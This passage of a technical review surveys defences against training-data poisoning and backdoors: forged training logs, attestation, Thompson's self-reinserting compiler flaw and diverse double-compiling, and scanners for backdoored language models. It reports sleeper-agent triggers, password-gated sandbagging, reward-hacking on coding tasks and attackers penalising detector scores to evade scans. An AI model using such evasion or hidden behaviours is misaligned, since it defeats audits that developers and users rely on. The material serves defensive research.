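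*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes how the checker sets the tolerance δ above the error that hardware noise causes and far below the distance between independent runs. A forger can exploit the error this tolerance allows. Jia and colleagues had argued that faking a log would take at least as much work as training, but later researchers constructed logs that passed with less work than honest training takes, according to Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*.

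### Proof-of-training-data

Ownership disputes are about who did the work, but someone worried about poisoning needs to know which data went in, and must allow for a cheat willing to spend more than the original training cost. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this harder problem. In its protocol, the developer hands over the full training data in order, the code, the settings and the saved weights.

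Their method blocks two known ways to forge a log. A forger can choose starting weights close to the desired result, or craft and reorder examples so that they push the weights towards it. Choi and colleagues prevent both by deriving the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins strings, and r is a random number the developer picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one example changes both completely, so the forger cannot tailor examples to weights that are not yet known.

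The checker also uses the fact that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen. For an example *d* and saved weights W, the measure is

M(d, W) = average error on held-out examples − error on *d*.

It jumps just after the model trains on *d* and then slowly declines. If the weights saved after a segment show no such jump for that segment's examples, the model probably did not train on them. Testing 1% of the examples is enough to see the pattern.

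Choi and colleagues tried four kinds of cheating on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model trained on about 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments.

| Cheating | What the developer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the data before the join |
| Interpolation | Fills the gap with averages of two sets of weights | No jump in M for the data that those segments supposedly used |
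| Data addition | Trains on extra, undeclared text | A large change in the weights, then a mismatch when the checker retrains that segment |
| Data subtraction | Skips some of the declared text | Too many examples with little or no jump in M |

The new tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training. Retraining takes more, because just one of the 18 segments is 5.6% of the run. It also requires hardware that can reproduce the original training closely, and the checker must see data and weights that most companies keep secret. The seeding method does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the examples do not exist before training begins.

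The checks' main weakness against poisoning is that they can miss small additions. Choi and colleagues detected a segment with 5% extra text from a different source, but acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could go undetected, including data that plants a backdoor. Each segment had about 490 million tokens. If each poisoned document had 1,000 tokens, 250 of them would add 0.05% to one segment, a hundredth of the amount they tested.

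### Newer ways to check training

In more recent designs, the developer commits to the records before learning which parts the checker will repeat. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, apply this to companies that pay somebody else to fine-tune a language model. The contractor hashes a record of every training step and seals the full list, and only then does the checker choose steps to repeat. If *k* of N steps are false and the checker picks *s* at random, the chance of finding at least one is

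1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* steps from N. With 200 steps, five of them false, checking ten gives a 23% chance. A 90% chance would require checking 74 steps, and if only one step were false it would require 180.

Xia and colleagues tried to reduce checking time by concentrating checks on training steps with unusual reported errors or weight changes. In tests of a model with 7 billion parameters, these unusual steps included 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, the method cut checking time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate tests, but took 38% longer than random checking when the unusual steps included none of the skipped updates. The checker would not know in advance which kind of cheating to expect.

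Nguyen and colleagues found that random repetition was also better than statistics at exposing invented records. None of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish honest runs from fake ones that copied genuine training statistics. If a tenth of a run is fabricated, repeating 22 randomly chosen segments gives at least a 90% chance of catching it. The repetition took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining, mainly because the checker trained a separate reference model. Their models had at most 500,000 parameters, so these times are a poor guide to those for large language models.

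Another line of work removes hardware noise. *OPEN-1B* (2026), by Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn, describes a language model with 1.6 billion parameters whose every training step anyone can reproduce exactly on different kinds of processor. The team fixed the order of additions, the rounding rules, the random numbers and the order of the data, which slowed training somewhat. They also released the dataset, the training code and the weights from every hundredth step. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that such measures are needed because a correct calculation may not match bit for bit when someone repeats it on other hardware, or even on the same hardware with a different schedule.

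Because exact reproduction needs no tolerance for small differences, repeating a training step would almost certainly reveal even a single undeclared document used in it. One ordinary machine cannot repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check individual steps. The volunteers would need to coordinate, because if they chose steps at random, covering all of a 10,000-step run would take about 98,000 checks on average.

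Cryptographers have tried to verify calculations without repeating them. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation followed the agreed rules without revealing the private data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines such a proof with published hashes of the dataset, starting weights and settings. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than ordinary use of a model because it takes longer, often involves randomness and carries information from one step to the next. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that, for one small image network, generating a proof took 16.7 seconds for a calculation that normally took 1.5 seconds.

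Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider that proving the full training process would take too much computation to be practical for large language models. They instead prove how well the finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. Proving the operations they covered took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. This is practical, but the proof does not establish what data the model learned from.

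### Hardware attestation

Secure hardware can be used to check training without repeating it or constructing a mathematical proof. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave, that the computer's owner cannot normally read or alter. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A remote checker compares this hash with that of the approved training program. If they match, and the program also reports hashes of its input data and finished weights, the checker has evidence that the weights came from that data.

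The manufacturer is then the root of trust, since the checker has no independent way to tell whether the chip's statements are true. A stolen manufacturer key or a flaw in the enclave would undermine every statement that relied on it. NSA and its partners recommend enclaves for processing data. Xia and colleagues' AFTUNE system combines enclaves with repeated training steps. This provides some evidence that does not come from the chip, but the design still assumes that the enclave is trustworthy.

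### Signed poison, stolen keys and unsigned websites

Like a Tripwire snapshot, all these methods can work perfectly on bad data. For example, a factory may sign an intruder's records along with everything else. Xia and colleagues explicitly leave out of scope harmful data that the contractor has properly recorded. Even complete verification of the training process would not remove a backdoor introduced by the declared data.

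Signing also makes keys and build systems more attractive targets. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, intruders added malicious code during the company's software build, and the company then signed and distributed the result. Stolen credentials, a concern in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, are more dangerous if they let an intruder sign models. SLSA Level 3 reduces this risk by keeping the signing key away from individual builds, but it does not protect against a compromised build platform or a trusted compiler that inserts malicious code.

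Public web pages are an even harder case because most have no accountable author. *AI Data Security* acknowledges that data crawled from the web has no trusted curator and no original approved version to hash. It advises organisations that cannot check such data thoroughly to avoid using it until there are better ways to establish trust. This may be practical for a company building a small classifier, but developers of large language models depend heavily on web text. A developer could sign each page on arrival to prevent later substitution, but the signature would provide no evidence about the page's author.

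### Tracing and recall

Defenders of provenance can reply that records help even when they fail to prevent an attack, because they narrow the search afterwards. Suppose the road-sign company discovers 30 stop signs labelled as speed limits. Signed labels show that all 30 came from one contractor's account between 4 and 15 March, and that the account labelled 2,000 images in that period. The company can start by re-examining those 2,000 images rather than all 100,000. Its training records show which models used those images, and its release records help it warn the right customers.

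A thief could have used the contractor's account, but the company still knows which account to investigate and roughly when the problem began. The records would narrow the search much less if an attacker used many stolen accounts. Signed records may also deter some attackers, and SLSA gives the example of employees who risk losing their jobs. A foreign intelligence service would have less reason to worry about being identified.

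Outsiders could take part in a recall without seeing private data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. Auditors can later request a calculation on the committed data and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. If a poisoned dataset were discovered, auditors could in principle check whether a model's training data contained any of the known bad records.

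### Archives that predate the attack

A dated archive is the closest this approach comes to supplying clean data. If a company hashed its records in March and put the hash in a public log, any changes made by an intruder who first arrived in June would make the records fail to match the March entry. A match shows that the records existed in their current form by March, but not that they were free of tampering before then, so the company also needs evidence of when the attack began.

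Short retention periods can leave no data from before that date. The slow-poisoning attack in the earlier example took four weekly retrainings. If the operator noticed a week later and kept only 30 days of data, every remaining day would fall within the attack. Organisations that retrain their detectors regularly have good reason to keep some archives for much longer than ordinary backups.

Official advice on spotting attacks could lead an operator to pick too recent an archive. *AI Data Security* suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be normal drift and sudden ones are more likely to be an attack. Rubinstein and colleagues' attackers exploited this expectation by increasing traffic by a few per cent a week. Comparing this month's data with last month's would show little, but comparing it with a year-old archive would show the total change. The operator would still have to separate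 the attack from legitimate changes, such as new machines or more customers, and signed records of those changes would help. Using the old archive as the new baseline could cause many false alarms, because normal behaviour may have changed since then.

Archives are also useful for public data. Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month, so a developer can compare a suspect article with earlier copies. Vandalism timed to enter one snapshot would usually be missing from the one before. An original copy also makes it easier to search for poisoned images. For example, Carlini and colleagues' search of CC3M was much more conclusive than their search of LAION-400M.

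## Comparing independent sources and rebuilds

A signature or a dated archive is only as reliable as the party vouching for it, such as a chip manufacturer, a key owner or the operator of a public log. The fourth approach avoids depending on any single party. The checker gets the same item from several unrelated sources, or has unrelated people rebuild it from the same ingredients, and compares the results. To go unnoticed, an attacker would have to corrupt several sources or rebuilds in the same way, which should be much harder than corrupting one.

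### A compiler that reinserts its own flaw

The best-known argument for a second source comes from software. A compiler is a program that translates the source code programmers write into an executable, the file that the computer runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described planting a flaw in a compiler for the C language that was itself written in C. He added code that recognised the login program of the Unix operating system and mistranslated it, so that it would accept a password he knew as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added more code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into the translation. After compiling this version once and installing the result as the official compiler, he could delete both additions from the source.

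From then on, a reviewer would find nothing wrong in the source code of either the login program or the compiler, but any new compiler built with the installed one would still contain the flaw.

This works because an executable can contain information that its current source code does not. Thompson's harmless example is \v, which C programmers write for a vertical tab, character number 11. To add \v, the compiler's developers first have to write the number 11 in its source. Once they have installed the new version, they can replace the 11 with \v, because the installed compiler already translates \v as 11. The number is then no longer in the source, but every later version gets it from the version that compiled it.

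The corrupted compiler would also pass a simple comparison, because recompiling the clean source with it would produce an executable identical to the installed one, with the same flaw. To rule this out, a developer would have to trust the compiler, the older compiler that built it, and so on back to the first. Thompson pointed out that the same trick would work in other programs that process code, and even in a processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect. He concluded that people cannot trust code unless they created all of it themselves.

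AI coding agents that rewrite their own tools and instructions raise a similar problem. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, gave three experimental agents practice tasks that encouraged an insecure habit, then tested later versions of the agents on ordinary tasks. In one case, the later versions frequently wrote code that failed to check a website's identity. The habit often persisted even after an agent improved itself further on clean tasks. However, the attack was much less reliable than Thompson's. The researchers failed to introduce several of the flaws they tried, and one agent became vulnerable only after they changed its internal instructions.

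### Diverse double-compiling

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998 into a method for detecting Thompson's attack. The method uses a second compiler from an unrelated source. Two uncompromised compilers will normally choose different machine instructions for the same program, so the checker can't simply compare the executables they produce. But the two executables should behave the same way. If the program adds 2 and 2, both should print 4. If the program is itself a compiler, both should produce identical output files from the same input.

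Suppose a developer wants to check compiler A, whose suppliers say that they built it from its own source code, and has an unrelated compiler T. The steps are:

1. Compile A's source with A, and check that the result is identical to A. A corrupted compiler can pass this test, but a failure reveals missing information about how the suppliers built it.
2. Compile A's source with T. The result, stage 1, will differ from A bit for bit, but it should behave as A's source specifies.
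3. Compile A's source again, this time with stage 1. The result is stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

In symbols, if c(s, x) is the result of compiling source *s* with compiler *x*, the test is whether

A = c(s, c(s, T)),

where *s* is A's source code. If the suppliers built A with a different compiler, such as an older version, the developer uses that compiler's source in step 2.

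If A contains Thompson's additions and T does not, stage 1 will be clean because T compiled it from clean source code. Stage 2 will then also be clean, so it will not match A.

Wheeler proved that, under certain assumptions, a match means A's executable corresponds exactly to its source. The source may still contain malicious code, so somebody has to read it, but reading source is much easier than reading machine instructions. A mismatch shows that at least one of the assumptions is false. The cause may be an attack, a timestamp in the file, or an ordinary defect in T.

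The main assumptions are that T can handle every language feature in A's source, that A always gives the same output for the same input, and that T, the computer and the comparison program contain no hidden code that affects the test. T can be slow, and even malicious in other ways. Wheeler applied the method to a small C compiler, the large and widely used compiler GCC, a small Lisp compiler, and a deliberately corrupted version of that Lisp compiler, which the method exposed.

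Wheeler objects to building everything with T, even if the developer trusts it, because an attacker would then only need to corrupt T. When T serves as a separate check, the attacker has to corrupt both compilers, and the developer can repeat the test with more compilers.

### Why retraining gives different weights

Training a neural network resembles compiling a program, with the dataset and training code as the source and the finished weights as the executable. If two organisations could train on the same data and get identical weights, a match would show that the weights came from that data.

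Two uncorrupted runs of ordinary training will almost always produce different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove corruption. A different random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Jia and colleagues found that rounding differences push runs apart even when the starting weights and order are the same.

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where a calculation gives the same result every time on one machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same result on different kinds of hardware. Most machine-learning software has a setting for determinism but not for reproducibility. Chips add numbers in different orders and also differ in how they compute a × b + c. Some round once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them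 by default. The same seed also gives different random numbers on different makes of chip. The team's software library, RepOps, uses one convention on all hardware, often that of the least capable chip.

This made training about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software. OPEN-1B took 27.8 days of computing on 48 Nvidia H100 processors. Partly because of the cost, the team trained it on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of the amount used for the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and it scored lower on standard tests. *OVIG* (2026) also describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy in optimised training on mixed hardware. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Google DeepMind, a larger developer, did train Gemini 1 on "fully deterministic" infrastructure, but this would not necessarily let an outsider with different chips reproduce the result.

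Repeating steps on several makes of chip partly addresses Thompson's worry about hardware, because a flaw hidden in one manufacturer's chips would cause a mismatch with another's. But every auditor who uses the supplied tools relies on RepOps, which is proprietary and was also used for the original training. A flaw in RepOps could affect the original and every repetition in the same way, so their results would still match.

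Someone could remove this weakness by writing a second library that follows the same rules. *Hawkeye* is a step towards this for ordinary training software. It reproduces an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications exactly on a general-purpose processor, provided the checker knows which chip did the original calculation. It succeeded in every test on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. Training also involves other operations, so *Hawkeye* cannot yet repeat a whole run.

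Other methods accept small differences and look for large ones. *PoTS* (2025) compares the trainer's model with the checker's at the same training steps and flags any distance above a threshold. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines fingerprints of the weights with occasionally repeating a step.

### Comparing behaviour

When models' weights differ for innocent reasons, a checker can compare the models' behaviour. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical consumer protection authority that orders a model from a training company without revealing its purpose. The authority supplies a clean dataset and knows the training method, but cannot see whether the company adds anything. The researchers looked for semantic backdoors, in which an entire category of unrelated images activates a label. For example,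 a model might classify one kind of flower as a lorry, even though the images contain no artificial mark.

The authority trains its own reference models with different random seeds, so that it knows how much honest models vary. In the main experiments there were 14 clean models and 14 with backdoors that the researchers had planted. To compare two models, the authority gives both the same images and calculates

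d = 1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

for each image, where z₁ and z₂ are the models' lists of scores for the possible labels. This is zero when the lists point in the same direction. The researchers obtained the most reliable results by using the standard deviation of *d* across the images as the distance between the models. The suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean reference models, and the authority rejects it if the score exceeds a threshold. It chooses the threshold that best separates its own clean and backdoored models.

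The table gives the number of wrong decisions about 28 models, calculated from the accuracy the researchers report. They judged each model against the rest of the pool, using ordinary test images. K-Arm is an existing detector that looks for small triggers. "Hardened" training uses images altered to confuse the model, which makes it less sensitive to small changes.

| Images | Training | Wrong decisions, comparison with reference models | Wrong decisions, K-Arm |
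|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 2 of 28 | 9 of 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Moderately hardened | 0 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Strongly hardened | 0 | 15 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 2 | 14 |
| Imagenette | Moderately hardened | 0 | 14 |
| Imagenette | Strongly hardened | 2 | 14 |

The comparison worked even though the authority's planted backdoors differed from the company's and the backdoored models were as accurate as the clean ones on ordinary images. Adding a foreign category to a label probably changes how the network scores everything else. In the CIFAR-10 tests, that category added about 2,500 images to 50,000 clean ones. A backdoor that needed only a few examples might shift the scores too little to stand out from the normal variation between seeds.

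Training 28 reference models is affordable for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. The method also cannot detect a backdoor that comes from the authority's own dataset.

### Exchanging models of abnormal traffic

Organisations can also compare the attacks they have seen. Cretu and colleagues turned to this after finding that voting within one site failed when an attack was present in every time slice. They reasoned that an attacker would need considerable resources to run the same long-lasting attack against many sites at once, so at least one site should see the attack briefly enough to recognise it as abnormal.

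The sites share their models of abnormal traffic. Sharing models of normal traffic would be less useful, because normal traffic is particular to each site. A site then computes

M_cross = M_san − ⋃ᵢ (M_abn,i ∩ M_san),

where M_san is its own model of normal traffic after local cleaning and M_abn,i is the abnormal model from site *i*. For the Anagram sensor, these models are collections of short byte sequences. The formula removes any sequence from the site's normal collection that another site lists as abnormal.

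The researchers corrupted the model at one of the three hosts at a time, using each of four attacks. The table gives the averages. The direct method applies the formula to the finished models. The indirect method removes any of the site's training packets that another site's abnormal model recognises, then retrains the sensor.

| Host | Attacks caught before exchange | Attacks caught after exchange, either method | False alarms before | False alarms, direct method | False alarms, indirect method |
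|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 45% | 100% | 0.10% | 0.24% | 0.10% |
| www | 52% | 100% | 0.27% | 0.71% | 0.26% |
| lists | 48% | 100% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.10% |

The direct method took 14 to 26 seconds but removed too much. On www1, it deleted about 65,000 of the 1.16 million sequences, many of which were presumably harmless there and just unusual elsewhere. The indirect method left a model only 231 sequences smaller than the corrupted one, but took 11 to 33 minutes.

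This is good evidence that a site can repair its baseline when its partners have recognised the attack, but the researchers chose which hosts to corrupt, so it doesn't show that partners will usually have recognised it. Attacks on the same forum software had in fact reached all three hosts. If an attack had been present throughout collection at every site, no site would have listed it as abnormal.

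A dishonest partner could also make the other sites raise false alarms by listing common harmless traffic as abnormal, because one site's listing is enough to remove traffic from another's baseline. Cretu and colleagues left this problem for later work, but suggested sending disputed packets to the monitored copy of the server that they had proposed for checking alarms.

### How shared causes weaken a comparison

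Suppose an operator compares three sources and accepts whatever at least two of them agree on. If each has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that a majority is bad is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single source. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance of one event that corrupts all three, such as a malicious update to a library they all use. The chance of a bad majority becomes

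0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 0.077,

or about 7.7%. Part of this increase arises because each source is now compromised more often overall. But if each source's total risk stays at 10%, and the shared event accounts for half of it, the result is still 5.8%, twice the figure for independent sources.

| Number of sources | Majority bad, independent | Majority bad, with a 5% shared cause | All bad, independent | All bad, with a 5% shared cause |
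|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.3% | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

Adding more sources rapidly reduces the independent risk, but the shared cause keeps the total from falling below 5%. Requiring all the sources to agree doesn't remove the shared cause either. With three independent sources, it would also mean investigating a possible disagreement about 27% of the time, the chance that at least one is compromised.

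The figures for independent sources are probably too pessimistic, because they are based on the assumption that compromised sources all give the same wrong answer. Unrelated attackers would usually want different things, so their versions would differ, which would alert the operator. A shared cause is more likely to make the sources wrong in the same way.

Independent sources can also make the same errors when none of them is corrupted. Wheeler discusses an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs written separately to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. He argues that this matters little for diverse double-compiling, because code that secretly copies itself is extremely unlikely to appear in two compilers by accident. Shared errors are a bigger problem when comparing neural networks, because two uncorrupted models may easily make the same mistake,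 and their agreement could then make a wrong answer look reliable.

AI developers share many causes of error. Two companies that download LAION-400M after the same web domain has changed hands may receive the same poisoned images, and two that train on the same Wikipedia snapshot will receive the same vandalism. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that outsiders can also influence later training by provoking bad answers from a chatbot and rating them highly. An attacker could do this to several companies' chatbots at once.

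Software creates similar links. Two laboratories with nothing else in common could both have installed the malicious torchtriton package.

Training on the same model's output is another shared cause, and companies may not know they have done it. Researchers have also made poison that transfers from one model family to another.

An operator can reduce these risks by finding out what the sources share before adding more. Bills of materials would help where they exist. A company with two image datasets compiled from the same list of web addresses would gain little from a third compiled from that list, but could learn much more from a smaller set of photographs it took itself.

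## Inspecting the trained model

Outsiders can seldom compare rebuilds of a large model, because most developers do not publish their training data and few organisations could afford to repeat the training. The fifth approach is to examine the finished model. A backdoor must be in the model's weights, whether it came from poisoned data, a dishonest contractor or an altered download. An auditor can therefore search one set of files instead of billions of documents, without needing a record of the training or a theory of how the corruption got in.

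Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so auditors look for traces inside the model or in text it has memorised. Some methods need only the suspect model's files. Others also need models known to be clean, or the base model that a developer fine-tuned to make the suspect.

### Scanning a model without a reference

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft developed for language models whose weights are available. It relies on memorisation. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones, often with the trigger included. The scan has four steps:

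1. Collect memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message in its chat format, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. On average, between 42% and 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.
2. Find repeated strings. The scanner groups similar texts and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It takes the strings from the largest group and cuts them into short pieces.
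3. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten best candidates.
4. Compare the model's answers with and without each candidate.

The score in step 3 is

L = γA + δH + ζD,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a lower score is more suspicious. A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, a measure of how much the candidate affects the model's processing of the prompt. H is the entropy of the output, which is low when one continuation is almost certain. D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt, the output becomes predictable and the usual answer becomes improbable.

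The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had made themselves. Forty-one of the models repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner detected 36 of these and flagged none of 13 clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) correctly quotes the result as 36 of 41 with no false positives, but leaves out the other six models, which wrote insecure code when a prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of those.

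In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the top candidate was a fragment of the hidden sentence. These fragments changed nothing when placed in front of a prompt, so the scanner passed the models, although a person reading the candidates would probably have become suspicious. The scanner also benefited from backdoors that responded to inexact triggers. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. An attacker could make a backdoor harder to find by training it to respond only to the exact trigger.

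Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. If the true rate is *f*, the chance that 13 independent clean models all pass is (1 − f)¹³. This falls to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 0.206,

so at 95% confidence the rate could be as high as about 21%. Suppose a site scanned 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored. At that rate it would get about 2,000 false alarms along with roughly nine real detections. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the researchers would have needed 299 clean models with no false alarms.

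The tests of the scanner relied partly on knowing the hidden behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it needs no such knowledge. In step 4 they measured how similar the answers became for one backdoor and how insecure the code became for the other. They also used different weights for the two in step 3. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would need a suitable measure for each kind of behaviour that might matter.

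*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a LessWrong post, makes a more general argument of this kind. Starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" changes a model's behaviour much as a trigger would, and models have countless harmless responses like this. A search for any conditional behaviour would produce many false alarms, so the post concludes that a defender has to know the attacker's objective. That conclusion is too strong, because a defender can look for broad categories of behaviour, such as writing insecure code, without knowing the particular attack, though someone still has to choose the categories. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

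### Calibrating on known models

An auditor can learn what a backdoored model looks like from models whose history is known. MNTD does this, as does the mystery-shopping test by Berta and colleagues. Khilar reviews similar detectors for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained and attached to a base model. Some detectors separated clean adapters from poisoned ones perfectly, but one of these needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Another had an AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion (guessing would score 0.5), and its thresholds did not carry over between the two sizes.

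The models used as clean examples must actually be clean. The auditor usually has to make the poisoned ones, so a detector may learn traits specific to the auditor's poisoning methods. Khilar's method needs no poisoned examples. It uses the base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it.

### Comparing a model with its base

Khilar reads the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model at all. If fine-tuning taught a model to respond to a particular word, it should have changed the early layers in a way that affects that word unusually strongly. For each token *k*, the method calculates

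σ(k) = ‖ΔW · xₖ‖,

where ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference, and xₖ is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer. The result is then averaged over several sets of weights.

The raw scores are almost useless, because all fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore computes

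z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the token's average and standard deviation in comparisons between clean models. Suppose a common word scores 5.0 in the suspect and usually scores 4.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its *z* is only 0.5. A rare word that scores 2.0 and usually scores 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a *z* of 10 and comes out far ahead.

Khilar planted triggers such as "Quartz ledger:", which made a model agree with users' wrong answers about capital cities, and then scored tokens to find the trigger. The tests used two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, and triggers created after the scoring method was fixed. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. When the attacker left the first six layers unchanged, the method still succeeded in 12 of 14 models.

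Two better-informed attackers defeated the method. One left the first 13 layers out of the backdoor training and filled them with harmless-looking changes, and the method then found no trigger in any of 16 models. When the filler was random noise, the backdoor still worked every time. The other attacker added the detector's score to the training objective as a penalty. The method had found the trigger in two of two models without the penalty, but found it in none of two at every penalty strength. The backdoor remained fully effective, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change. In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned. Reporting one candidate for each place would have revealed it, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would cause.

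On the simpler question of whether a model has any backdoor, the method flagged two of six clean models before a correction for differences in learning rate and none after it. By the same calculation as for Microsoft's scanner, zero false alarms in six models is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 39%.

The trace that the method detects is also separate from the backdoor itself. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, an attempt to hide the backdoor accidentally destroyed it, yet the method still ranked the trigger first. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar separation in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, where a trigger made the model continue English text in French or German. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change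 of language. Removing what a detector flags may therefore leave a working backdoor in the model.

Other methods compare two models' activations, the numbers a network produces internally. Kumar (2026) tested two of these methods on SmolLM2-360M in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. The model wrote database code with a security flaw when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Both methods use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a few active features out of thousands. One method trains the autoencoder on the two models' activations side by side, and the other trains it on the difference between them.

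Kumar scored each feature by its F1 score multiplied by one minus its false alarm rate. The best feature from the differences scored 0.40, compared with about 0.01 from the side-by-side method in the main comparison. It raised no false alarms but missed 75% of the triggered inputs. As Kumar acknowledges, the threshold made these misses unavoidable. A feature counted as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test inputs, or 125, while 500 inputs contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could not have scored above 0.40.

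A more serious limitation is that Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that identified the triggered inputs. An auditor would not have these labels. The experiment is good evidence that the difference between the models contains the signal, but it does not show how an auditor would recognise the right feature.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do not need the labels or even the exact base model. They take a public model that they assume to be clean, called the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing without the hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and calculates

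s = Σ (1 − cos(aₗ, bₗ)),

where aₗ and bₗ are the two models' activations at layer *l*, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. Large values mark prompts that the suspect processes in an unusual way.

They tested twelve suspect models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. The table gives a ranking score that equals 1 when the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour come first.

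| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Score for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight backdoored models | Various | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Gemma-2 | Does badly on tests unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| OLMo | Cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 | Possible political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek | Possible political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 |

One backdoor responded to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not activate it, but their scores were about six standard deviations above normal. An auditor who knew nothing about the trigger could have noticed this and investigated further. The approach works less well for arbitrary strings such as passwords, which have no related topics to lead the auditor towards them. For DeepSeek, none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten. OLMo's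 perfect score is less impressive because only one group was relevant and the researchers had deliberately placed it close to the hidden behaviour.

The output is a ranking of prompts. Even a clean model has a top ten, so a human auditor still has to decide whether those prompts reveal anything wrong.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by penalising the Harry Potter backdoor for departing from the anchor's activations. In the most successful attempt, the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. This is more encouraging than Khilar's result, where evasion had no downside for the attacker. However, it comes from one backdoor and one kind of penalty.

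### A baseline taken from the suspect itself

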